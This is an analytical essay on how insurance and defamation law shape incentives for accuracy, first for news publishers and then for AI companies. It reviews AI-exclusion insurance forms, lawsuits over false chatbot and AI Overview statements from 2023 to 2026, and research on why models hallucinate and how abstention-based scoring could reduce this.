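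Economists call this loss of care moral hazard. Abraham's main argument is that it is partly a good thing in libel. Insurance pays for the defense even when the publisher wins, which adds to the breathing space that *Sullivan* gave speakers. Abraham cites a study of 246 cases against major media companies between 2009 and 2020. The defendants won slightly more than half outright on motions before trial, but they or their insurers still had to pay the lawyers.

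He is surely right that courts and scholars should have taken this into account. But he does not know what share of publishers are insured, and only believes it is well over half among traditional media. His argument also concerns how much gets published and barely addresses how much of it is true. In the kickback example, the policy that lets the publisher afford to run the true story would make the story just as cheap to publish if the three employees were lying.

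### How insurers try to restore care

Insurers lose money when their customers become careless, so they try to prevent carelessness. Abraham describes four methods they use, but there is little evidence that any of them improves journalism.

**Pricing.** A publisher that wants cover fills out a long application. One insurer's fourteen-page form asks how the publisher uses outside lawyers before publication, checks its work for accuracy and handles requests for corrections. In an interview with Czajkowski in *Why media liability insurance is key*, the insurance broker Rina Hamzey recommends that newsrooms use the form as a checklist. Abraham thinks it indisputable that pricing has a considerable effect, but he offers no measurement of it and says insurers seldom tell customers how their answers affected the price.

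Hamzey lists revenue, state and site content as the factors that insurers use to set rates. An investigative outlet pays more than one covering tamer subjects, and some insurers refuse to quote it a price. This gives a publisher a reason to change its subjects rather than to get its facts right. Suits can also raise a publisher's price even if it won them. Under the group policies that Nieman Lab described, a writer could not get the basic rate if any past suit had cost more than the deductible, even if the writer had done nothing wrong.

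**Partial cover.** A retention is the part of a claim that the publisher must pay before its insurer does. The nonprofit magazine Mother Jones was sued over an article about a Republican donor, and the defense took three years and cost an estimated $3 million. The magazine won, but at least $750,000 of the cost came out of its own budget, partly because it chose to defend a local reporter whom its policy didn't cover. Accurate reporting had not prevented the suit. When a defense is expensive enough to exhaust the retention, the publisher pays the full retention whether it wins or loses, so the retention deters articles about litigious people more than it deters mistakes.

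Exclusions have little effect in ordinary libel cases, since insurers seem to accept that their policies cover actual malice. They matter mainly when somebody uses a publication to injure a person on purpose.

**Advice and review.** There is little sign that insurers require news organizations to have a lawyer read risky stories before publication. Abraham cites a 2023 market survey of the fifteen insurers that offered media liability cover. Five provided no help with managing risk, seven offered access to experienced claims staff, and one provided a guide to keeping records. Only two offered prepublication review, as 80 free, optional hours with a law firm. Customers who were already careful were presumably the most likely to use them.

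In documentary film, by contrast, an insurer may review a project before agreeing to cover it. Ros Breese (2026), in *The Stories that don’t get written*, describes how her company, Tokio Marine HCC, works with specialist media lawyers to assess a contentious project's defamation risk and whether its reporting meets legal standards. Broadcasters such as the BBC and Channel 4 require production companies to have this cover before they will commission or show investigative work, so a small producer has to pass an insurer's review to get such work on the air.

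Breese sells this insurance and naturally believes that the review strengthens journalism, but she gives no figures for how many projects it improved or stopped. Her account is still the best evidence that insurers can bring about real checking, and it suggests that they will when they can review the work before insuring it. A documentary is a single, finished work, so the insurer can read the script first. Newspaper insurers can't read every issue in advance, so they rely on questions about procedures.

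Hamzey describes it as routine for an underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure a customer and at what price) to ask a publisher after a suit what it has changed to prevent a similar one. The underwriter has reason to be satisfied whether a newsroom answers that it now requires two documents for every accusation or that it no longer covers local developers.

### Insurers start to exclude generative AI

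Most companies that use AI are not publishers and have never bought media liability insurance. If a roofing company's chatbot tells a customer that a rival is under investigation, the roofer would look to its commercial general liability policy, which American businesses ordinarily buy to cover accidents such as a customer's fall. Coverage B of that policy pays for "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation.

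Since January 2026, insurers have had a standard way to remove that protection. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the model forms that most American insurers use. One of its new forms, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A broader version also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. Both forms are optional, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

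Many insurers have prepared to exclude generative AI from coverage. Mark Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, counted such exclusions in state insurance filings. It found none in mid-2025 but 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The total averages about 82 records per jurisdiction, and an insurer that files in every state is counted many times. *AI Exclusions in Liability Insurance* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Smart Insurance AI, names AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American among the companies that have filed.

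A filing permits an insurer to use an AI exclusion, but nobody yet knows how many policies contain one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects most kinds of cover to include some version of the exclusion quickly, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, was more cautious. He told Insurance Journal that interest was high, but that any new exclusion tends to attract a lot of interest.

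The AI exclusions are worded very broadly. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that it makes no difference whether a business built or bought the AI tool, and that even incidental use may be enough to lose cover. If an employee writes a false sentence about a competitor and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, an insurer might argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. A court might well disagree, and Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* cautions that such broad language may not settle what is covered.

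Media insurers exclude certain conduct, such as malice, so a publisher can keep its cover by behaving well. These AI exclusions instead apply to a tool. A company loses its cover whether it has a person check every chatbot answer or checks nothing, so the exclusion itself doesn't encourage checking. Losing cover does restore the company's incentive to avoid mistakes, since it must pay for them itself. But as the kickback story showed, an uninsured speaker facing a large and uncertain bill often does best to say nothing. For the roofer, that probably means removing the chatbot or limiting it to opening hours and prices.

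The exclusions may be temporary. The law firm Fenwick compares them with the treatment of hacking losses, which older policies covered by accident because they did not mention them. Insurers first excluded those losses and then sold separate policies for them. Libel insurers also pulled back in the 1980s, but that shortage eased within a few years as the wider liability insurance market recovered. Separate cover for false AI statements about people may take longer to develop, because insurers have very few past claims on which to base a price.

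### Cover for model errors, and how far a test can go

Some specialists already sell cover for AI mistakes. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's, and the reinsurer Munich Re assess a model before they insure its performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to an audit. Rosanes found no replacement cover for contractors in the "admitted" market, meaning insurers that a state has licensed and whose policies it supervises.

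Testing a model is closer to what Breese's lawyers do with a documentary than to anything newspaper insurers do. But testing can miss damaging falsehoods about real people, which may be rare in any one sample and still common in total. Suppose a model makes one such statement in every 100,000 answers, and an auditor reads 10,000 answers chosen at random. The auditor has about a 90 percent chance of finding none, yet a product that gives a million answers a day will make about ten such statements daily. The auditor would need to read roughly 300,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

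An auditor can do better by testing where errors are likely, such as with questions about people who share a name with a criminal, or small companies in an industry where a state has sued somebody. An insurer that handles many claims would learn which questions to ask, much as newspaper lawyers learned to worry about wrong addresses in crime stories. A test of general accuracy could reveal almost nothing about a model's libel risk, even if the model scored very well.

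Such audits could also matter in court. Abraham criticizes negligence as a standard for libel because juries often have no outside standard and make up their own. In medical cases, juries can look to professional custom to judge what reasonable care is. No comparable custom exists yet for language models. If insurers required the same tests of every customer, lawyers would probably start citing them as evidence of what a careful company does. A lab that had skipped the tests would then be in a weaker position, whether or not it had bought insurance.

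### Which of these pressures will reach the labs

The application form will probably carry over to AI companies most easily. An underwriter can ask a company how it tests its model's answers about named people, how quickly it acts on complaints and whether it keeps records of what the model wrote. As with newspapers, the insurer will find it easier to verify that a procedure exists than that it works.

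Testing a chatbot before release is the nearest equivalent to reviewing an article before publication. If insurers charge more for investigative reporting, they are also likely to charge more for a chatbot that discusses crimes and lawsuits, and a company could lower its premium by blocking those subjects.

Retentions will work oddly for products that generate statements about millions of people. OneBeacon would treat a hundred versions of one false claim about one solar installer as a single occurrence. But false statements about a hundred unrelated companies would probably be a hundred occurrences, each with its own retention. If each claim cost $150,000 to defend and the retention were $1 million, the company would pay for all of them itself. The insurer would pay only if a single occurrence cost more than $1 million.

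A large lab may prefer to bear its own libel risk anyway. Abraham found that large media organizations already bear a significant part of theirs and buy insurance only for losses above that amount. A lab rich enough to bear all of it wouldn't have to fill out an insurance application, face an underwriter after a suit or submit to an audit it hadn't chosen.

A lab that insures itself would still have to pay for its mistakes. Like a newspaper without insurance, it would keep everything it saved by being more accurate, and in that respect its incentives would be better than an insured newspaper's. Whether it acts on them depends on whether the people who train and test the model ever see the legal bills. Buying insurance has a modest advantage here, because the lab would get a bill for the premium every year, even before anyone had sued.

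The labs' customers may apply some of the pressure that insurers don't. A bank or retailer whose insurance policy now excludes generative AI will want someone else to carry the risk, most obviously the company that made the model. It can ask that company to promise to pay any libel claims, or to provide proof of testing, as broadcasters ask production companies for proof of insurance. Large customers could probably get such terms, but a roofer with a chatbot on its website will most likely have to accept the standard contract. Nobody negotiates on behalf of the people a chatbot defames.

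## 2023 to 2026: how courts have treated defamatory AI answers

People can still sue when a chatbot defames them. By June 2026, the law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine such suits in US courts, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). No US court had awarded damages in such a suit by October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The main American rulings of 2026 decided only whether a case could continue or which court should hear it. Little law is settled yet, but each ruling gives a company's lawyers some idea of which precautions will help.

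### Walters v. OpenAI: warnings and effort

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt this because he sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen. He had also seen ChatGPT invent things before and knew its information predated the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

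A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman identifies three grounds for the ruling.

The court judged the answer's meaning by what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have believed. It concluded that, given OpenAI's repeated warnings and Riehl's own experience, such a reader would not have taken the answer as fact without trying to verify it, and Riehl himself had not believed it.

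Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would make the company liable "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors," which amounts to strict liability. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, which he needed to prove negligence. The court also classed him as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to avoid such errors were "industry-leading," and Walters did not try to rebut this.

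**Damages.** Walters admitted that the answer had done him no actual harm. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked for a retraction, which was required.

Warnings are by far the cheapest protection this ruling offers a lab. The papers that Annie Oakley sued could not have escaped liability by printing "some of our stories may be wrong" under their mastheads. Goldman observes that if a chatbot's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this kind of litigation is over. Yet a standard warning doesn't make answers more accurate or help readers identify which ones to doubt.

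The ruling may be narrower than that. Riehl had much better reasons for doubt than the fine print. ChatGPT had even told him that it could not provide the information he wanted, as a federal judge later noted in a ruling excerpted by Reason. A reader who asked about a stranger and got one fluent answer might reasonably have believed it. On this reading, *Walters* gives labs a reason to make their models express uncertainty when they are likely to be wrong, which would actually help readers.

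Rewarding OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination makes more sense, since they can make answers more accurate. But the court relied on unchallenged testimony about how hard the company had tried, and a company can try hard and still have a high error rate. Goldman also thinks OpenAI, as the dominant company, more or less sets the industry standard and so will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle. Justice Harlan's proposal in *Butts* would also have judged publishers by their industry's own practices, but by then newspapers had decades of practice to compare.

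Goldman reads the court as implying that steps against hallucination rule out actual malice. That goes too far if a company has received a specific complaint. The Journal News in Ohio interviewed several witnesses but still lost its libel case, because it avoided the one who could have settled whether its story was true. A lab whose general training is excellent could be just as reckless about a false sentence that someone had reported to it. Walters had not given OpenAI such a warning, so the court did not have to decide whether one would matter.

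### An arbitration and a settlement

Jeffery Battle, the technologist whom Bing had confused with a convicted terrorist, never got a public ruling on his claim. The court granted Microsoft's request to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that the lawsuit is on hold and that the docket does not show whether the arbitration has finished.

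Here a contract protected the company, regardless of how accurate its product was. An arbitration clause generally binds only people who have accepted it, so it should not stop someone who has never used the service from suing. But the largest AI companies also run email, search and office software, and many of the people their models write about are customers. If courts apply the clauses broadly, a large share of AI libel disputes could be decided in private, and other companies would learn little from them about what reasonable care requires.

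The activist Robert Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely identified him as a participant in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled four months later, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on AI bias. PPC Land reports that they did not disclose the exact terms, so the public doesn't know whether Meta paid him.

The settlement may have led Meta to fix its answers about Starbuck, but it seems less likely to help anyone less prominent. Advice on political bias would not stop a model from confusing two solar companies. Starbuck sued Google for $15 million that October. Adolph Ochs of the New York Times would have blamed the settlement for the new suit, but Starbuck had been complaining to Google since 2023 and might well have sued anyway.

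### Starbuck v. Google: what the company knew

Starbuck's case against Google depends heavily on earlier warnings. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) recounts them from Starbuck's complaint, accepting the allegations as true only to decide whether the suit could continue.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained on X again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. By then Google had combined Bard with its newer system, Gemini. He sent two letters, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

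Starbuck's suit concerns 22 answers that Google's AI products gave between August 14 and October 17, 2025, all after the second letter. They included accusations by an ex-wife who does not exist, a 2001 assault conviction, and a guilty plea after a shooting. Four placed him at the Capitol riot. Starbuck says the products also invented sources for their claims. According to PPC Land, a Google spokesman said the issues mostly involved Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023." That is hard to reconcile with answers given in 2025.

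Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. It did not argue that the answers were true. On July 24, 2026, Adams denied the motion in full.

The ruling depends heavily on Delaware's rules for complaints, which Volokh and Bambauer describe as unusually permissive. At this stage, the judge had to ask whether Starbuck could conceivably win, an easier test to meet than the one federal courts use.

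To allege publication, Starbuck said that two people had approached him about what Google's AI had told them. One asked whether the assault accusations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot. Google objected that Starbuck had not identified them. Adams held that he did not have to name them yet, although Starbuck's lawyer conceded they would probably have to be named and questioned later. Emotional distress was enough to allege damages.

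The letters were central to the question of actual malice. Neither side had given them to the court, so Adams did not know which statements they covered. But the case could continue because it was possible that the letters listed the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's answers, and that those people did nothing.

The two sides will now exchange evidence in discovery. They will need to establish what was in the letters, who read them, and which answers other people saw. Google also wants to rely on its disclaimers, as OpenAI did. Adams would not consider the disclaimers yet because there was no evidence of their wording or of whether anyone researching Starbuck had seen them.

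Google had also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring this in a complaint, but whether Google could have fixed it could be the most important question in the case. Removing a false association from a model may be hard, but a company can usually filter the model's answers.

### Can a chatbot confess for its owner?

Starbuck also relied on statements Google's AI generated about itself. These allegedly included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked. His figure for how many users had received false statements about him also came from the AI.

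Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe what its AI said about its own design while arguing that it habitually made up facts about his life. Google also suggested that manipulative questions had produced the supposed confession. Adams let both of Starbuck's claims stand for now, writing that the AI might be able to review its own programming and might have reported it accurately.

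This is the weakest part of the opinion. A language model describes its own design the same way it produces any other answer. It cannot look up its developers' motives unless someone has written them down and given it the document. If a user keeps suggesting that a model is politically biased, a confession may be the most likely continuation of the conversation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) makes the corresponding legal point that a chatbot's statements are not "admissions" by the company that runs it.

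The ruling doesn't require a jury to believe either claim. Google's own records should show far more reliably how many users saw the answers, and internal emails would be better evidence of a motive. But the two allegations helped Starbuck reach discovery, which is expensive for a defendant even if the allegations prove worthless. Labs therefore have some reason to train their models not to speculate about their makers' intentions, which would also make the models more accurate.

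### What Delaware rewards

*Starbuck* gives companies a reason to act on complaints. If Google can show that it investigated the letters and corrected the answers it could, Starbuck will struggle to prove that anyone there knowingly let the answers continue. Responding to complaints this way resembles the work of the New York World's Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play, which also acted after publication.

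Because actual malice depends on the state of mind of the people responsible for a publication, a lab might be tempted to avoid liability by leaving complaints with its lawyers and never telling its engineers. Google argued that notice to its legal department was not notice to the people responsible. Adams declined to accept this argument before discovery, reasoning that managing an AI system is a team effort. If courts adopt that view, keeping complaints from engineers will not protect a lab.

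Complaints about an earlier product may also matter. Google said the posts on X concerned Bard, which preceded Gemini, but Adams did not disregard them, partly because Google had merged the two products and they might share a flaw. A careful lab would therefore keep each confirmed complaint and test every new model against it. Newspapers kept lists of dangerous subjects for much the same reason, though buying a new printing press could not bring back an old false claim the way releasing a new model might.

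Starbuck moved to add three more claims only days after the ruling, as Mealey's (2026) reports.

### Keene v. Google: a link is no cure

On September 14, 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, considered warnings and citations in Jimmy Keene's suit against Google over four AI Overviews. Google had argued in January that, because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take Overviews as statements of fact, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). Durkin declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and Keene said his lawyer's test searches had not produced one.

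Google also argued that readers could have clicked the link to Wikipedia and discovered the mistake. Durkin thought the citation made the Overview more convincing, because people would assume it summarized the page. He also considered *Walters* different because Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had several signs that its answer was false, whereas an ordinary Google user has not asked for AI-written work.

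The ruling let Keene sue over three of the four Overviews. Two concerned a life sentence, one of them for murdering three women, and the third placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. The fourth, which he could not sue over, stated that he "was convicted of drug trafficking." This was much closer to the truth, because Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, although a court later expunged the conviction after he helped the FBI.

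Keene amended his complaint on October 14. He says in it that Google privately apologized and blamed an unknown error in its AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Yet on June 15, 2026, about a year after his complaints, an Overview again described him as serving life in Butner. Later Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin." Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin.

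As a limited public figure, Keene must prove actual malice. The second Butner answer would be strong evidence of it if Google had been told about the first and could have blocked the second. The "kingpin" answer is weaker evidence, because Keene had dealt drugs and Google may not have known that this exaggeration would appear. To be safe, Google would need to correct the confusion between Keene and the suspected killer he informed on, because a filter for a single sentence would miss the next version.

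The apologies show an awkward effect of making liability depend on knowledge. A company that tells a complainant "you are right, we made an error" creates evidence that it knew about the error. If it then fails to fix the problem, it may be worse off than if it had sent a vague reply. Lawyers may start discouraging candid apologies, even though many libel plaintiffs in the Iowa study mainly wanted to restore their reputations.

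### Cases that could settle more

Wolf River Electric's suit is probably a better test than either Starbuck's or Keene's. Google moved it from Minnesota state court to federal court but missed a deadline, and a federal judge sent it back in January 2026, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. The dispute over which court would hear the case took most of a year and did not address who was responsible for the false sentence. No ruling on the merits was known by the autumn.

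All three grounds that defeated Walters look weaker here. Wolf River says its customers believed the Overview and that it lost business as a result, and it probably won't have to prove actual malice. It will still need evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, such as testimony that other developers check whether a cited page names the company accused in the answer. A ruling on that point would give AI companies the first real guidance on how much checking the law requires.

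Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X involve a more familiar mistake, misreporting the outcome of a court case. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of selling crypto tokens without registration and of misleading investors. A court found that he had violated the registration rules but left the fraud accusations for trial. He then settled and paid a $100,000 penalty without admitting anything. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, answers from Google's AI and X's Grok nevertheless stated that a federal court had found him responsible for deception or fraud. Grybniak says such answers continued after he told the companies about them.

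Volokh points out that plaintiffs often sue newspapers for exaggerating a document in this way. A copy editor in the 1930s would have looked for this error. The SEC had accused him of fraud, but no court had found that he committed it. If the companies lose, they will have a reason to train models to distinguish accusations from findings. That incentive will be weaker if they win because the difference was too small to matter.

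Quinn Emanuel cites *Doe v. xAI*, filed in January 2026, as a sign that plaintiffs may also bring defamation claims over AI-generated images and video.

### Munich: the Overview is Google's own statement

On May 28, 2026, a Munich court went further than any of the American courts. Google's AI Overview had linked two publishing companies, which specialize in technology and history, to shady business practices. The warning notice behind that claim concerned a different company, which was actually suspected of illegal practices (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026).

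Google relied on the European rules that protect search engines. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is not directly liable for them unless it learns of an obvious violation and fails to act. Google argued that the Overview likewise presented third-party content that Google had not adopted as its own.

The court disagreed, finding that the Overview made "independent, new, and substantive statements" that appeared in none of the search results. Suing the owners of the linked pages would not have helped the publishers, because those pages did not contain the accusation and only Google could correct it. The court also rejected the argument that users could verify the Overview by following its links. Durkin later rejected a similar argument in Illinois.

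ASIS International reports that the publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year and that Google did not correct the answer. The court issued a temporary injunction and held that free-speech protection did not extend to the AI's statements. The court's main reasoning would apply even if Google had received no warning, because a company making its own statement cannot wait for someone else to point out that it is false.

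The German ruling seems to encourage prevention more strongly than anything in the American cases, but it puts limited financial pressure on Google. Under German law, the publishers do not have to prove fault to get an injunction, but an injunction only orders Google to stop and does not compensate them. To get damages, they would generally have to show at least negligence. The first false statement may therefore cost Google little beyond legal fees, while repeating it in violation of the injunction could bring a fine. The ruling mainly pressures Google to keep a known falsehood from recurring in any wording.

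Google has said it will appeal, which would take the case to Munich's Higher Regional Court. German procedure does not allow a further appeal over a temporary injunction, so the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, could rule on the question only in a separate, full lawsuit.

The second German court in Forrester's count is probably the one in Hamburg that issued an order against xAI in 2025 over a statement by Grok. Two lower courts do not settle the matter for Germany, let alone for the rest of Europe. But another court could easily adopt the reasoning, because it depends on the simple fact that the AI wrote something its sources did not say.

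### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from liability for other people's content. If a rival posted a fake review accusing Wolf River of fraud, Wolf River could sue the rival, but generally not the website that hosted the review. American courts have applied this protection even when the website's operator knew about the post and left it up.

If the law's immunity also covered AI answers, Starbuck's letters and Keene's complaints would make no difference. The argument for covering AI answers is that a model learns from text that other people wrote, and an AI Overview condenses pages that other people published. A search engine keeps its immunity when it displays a misleading snippet from a website, so perhaps it should also keep it when it displays a summary.

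The wording of Section 230 supports Volokh and Bambauer's view that the law does not cover what an AI generates. A company counts as a provider of information if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing that information. Section 230 also rests on the assumption that the injured person can sue another speaker. Nobody who wrote the pages about Minnesota's solar lawsuit accused Wolf River of anything, so if Google were immune, nobody would be liable for the accusation.

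The case for immunity is stronger when an AI quotes a page accurately. If a news site falsely calls a contractor a thief and the AI reproduces that sentence in quotation marks, the words clearly came from somebody else. Grybniak's suits fall in between, because the SEC made the accusation of fraud but the AI seems to have added the supposed court finding.

Google does not appear eager to test whether Section 230 protects it. The company made three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit, none based on Section 230, though it may still raise that defense later. Immunity would have been the quickest way to end the case if Google's lawyers had been confident in it, and losing on the question could have hurt the company in later cases.

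### Liability after notice

Volokh has proposed a middle course between immunity and liability for every hallucination. For public figures at least, an AI company would not be liable for a false statement that nobody at the company knew about, but would be liable if it learned that its product was making a specific false accusation and let this continue. His post on Starbuck's complaint applies the idea and suggests that letting a falsehood continue after the company has actual knowledge of it might amount to actual malice.

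American law has long treated bookshops and newsstands similarly. A bookseller is not liable for a libel in a book he sells until he knows or should know about it. An AI company, unlike a bookseller, built the system that produced the libel, which is a reason to expect more of it before anyone complains.

The proposal is attractive mainly because it directs the company's effort to errors that somebody has already found. Starbuck knows whether he has an ex-wife, so his letter gives Google, with little effort, an accurate fact-check that it could not easily have done in advance for millions of people. A company that responds well can keep answering questions without fearing a ruinous verdict over a mistake it could not have known about.

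The proposal would do much less for people who never see what a chatbot writes about them. It also relies on complainants to be honest. A contractor who did cheat his customers can still send a stern letter, and the company may find it cheaper to remove a true answer than to investigate. English lawyers already use this tactic against local newspapers. Requiring complainants to supply some evidence, such as a court record, would reduce the problem, but it is difficult to prove that one has never been accused of something.

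It is also unclear what a notice should cover, though it should probably cover a specific factual claim, in any wording. If it covered only the exact wording, the company could comply while its model repeated the accusation in other words. A notice covering anything false about the person would be too broad, because one letter about a life sentence would make the company responsible for a later mistake about drug dealing. If notices covered specific claims, Keene's original complaints would cover the second Butner answer, but "kingpin" would need a new complaint.

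### What each rule pays a company to do

The table compares what would most help a company under the reasoning of four courts. Only *Walters* was a final decision on the evidence, so the other entries could change.

| Case | What helps the company most | What it gains little from |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters*, Georgia | Warnings that the reader saw and understood, and documented work against hallucination | Preventing every error |
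| *Starbuck*, Delaware | Evidence that it investigated complaints and acted on them | Pointing to a disclaimer before discovery |
| *Keene*, Illinois | Correcting the answer after a complaint and keeping it corrected | Linking to a source that contradicts the answer |
| Munich | Never making the false statement, or stopping it at once | Arguing that users can check the links |

Companies can easily add a warning to every product in every country, so they will presumably keep using warnings whatever the courts decide. These warnings may give them less legal protection as products improve. Volokh's posts quote OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-4 model, which cautions that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. If people come to rely on AI answers because they are usually right, a court will find it harder to say that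 no reasonable reader would have believed one.

The other rules differ mainly in how much they encourage a company to prevent errors before anyone complains. Suppose a chatbot makes damaging false statements about 10,000 people in a year, and 200 of them find out and complain. Under a pure notice rule, the company might spend $1,000 per complaint to investigate and correct the statement, or $200,000 in all. A $5 million training and testing program that prevented 80 percent of the false statements would save it only $160,000, so a company that cared only about legal costs would skip the program.

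Now suppose that the company is also liable for the first false statement, and that each of the 200 people brings a claim costing $50,000. The program would cut the cost of claims from $10 million to $2 million, for a total of $7 million including the program. The company would save $3 million by preventing errors, which is what supporters of the stricter rule want.

But the company could also stop answering questions about private individuals. If those answers earn $3 million a year, stopping is cheaper than spending $7 million to keep them. The stricter rule makes the answers more accurate only if they are worth more than $7 million to the company. Under the notice rule, the company would keep answering, and nearly all the errors would remain. Cheaper ways of preventing false statements would improve this choice more than any of these rulings. A program that worked as well but cost $500,000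 would lower the total to $2.5 million, and the company would then keep answering.

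## 2023 to 2026: truthfulness training under liability pressure

Training may be the cheapest way for a lab to prevent false statements, because the lab pays for it once and it improves every later answer. Newspapers similarly taught reporters to have written proof before accusing anyone. If libel suits affect AI labs as they affected newspapers, the labs will train their models to make fewer unsupported claims, especially about named people and crimes.

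The prediction needs those words about named people and crimes. Labs want accurate models for many reasons, so errors would probably fall even if nobody had ever sued. Libel gives a lab a particular reason to make a model more careful about who robbed a bank than about who designed the building, even when the model is equally unsure of both. (So does ordinary decency, which complicates the test.)

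### Why models guess about obscure people

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would make things up even if its training text contained no errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Their proof compares writing true sentences with the apparently easier task of recognizing them.

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true sentences from the training text and random false ones. The model acts as the judge, and a sentence counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Let *m* be the share of sentences that it misjudges. Then the share of errors in the model's own writing is at least

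2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which is usually small after the first stage of training. For birthdays |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will also write wrong ones.

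Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make up at least 20 percent of birthdays after this first stage. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

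Lawsuits are like birthdays in this respect, since a solar installer's name and location don't reveal whether the state has sued it. They may be harder to get right, because often there was no lawsuit, and news sites seldom report that a company has not been sued. Private individuals and small businesses that appear in only a few documents are probably the most exposed to such errors. If they sue for libel, they usually need to prove only negligence.

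Labs could use training after the first stage to teach models to answer "I don't know," but Kalai and colleagues think the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right raises a model's expected score, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain. The researchers doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can fix this while the benchmarks labs compete on keep rewarding guesses.

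### Paying a model to abstain

Their remedy is to change the scoring of those main benchmarks. The instructions would state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

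which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure should expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. At 95 percent, it should expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, so it should answer.

A lab could use the same scoring in training and set the penalty according to what errors cost. In the earlier example, a chatbot makes damaging false statements about 10,000 people a year and faces 200 claims of $50,000, so the average false statement costs $1,000. If a correct answer earns the company one cent, an error costs 100,000 times that, and a penalty of 100,000 points corresponds to a confidence threshold of 99.999 percent. If the company were liable only after a complaint and spent $1,000 dealing with each one, the average false statement would cost $20, and the threshold would still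 be 99.95 percent.

No lab could easily confirm that a model was that reliable, because it would have to check hundreds of thousands of accusations. A model trained under a penalty of 100,000 would probably say "I don't know" to almost every question about wrongdoing, including questions about well-documented convictions, while a penalty of 9 might only make it careful. A lab would choose the milder penalty only if answering was worth much more than a cent, perhaps because users abandon a chatbot that keeps saying it doesn't know. A wrong answer about who designed a bank building would usually create no libel cost, so libel alone would give the lab no reason to penalize it.

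The scoring also works only if a model's confidence reflects its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is correct, which training can use. But a model can learn to abstain often without learning when to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on stated scoring rules in open models, draws this distinction in its title. A model that abstained on a random half of its questions would make half as many errors, but its remaining answers would be no more reliable.

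### What the labs' own tests show

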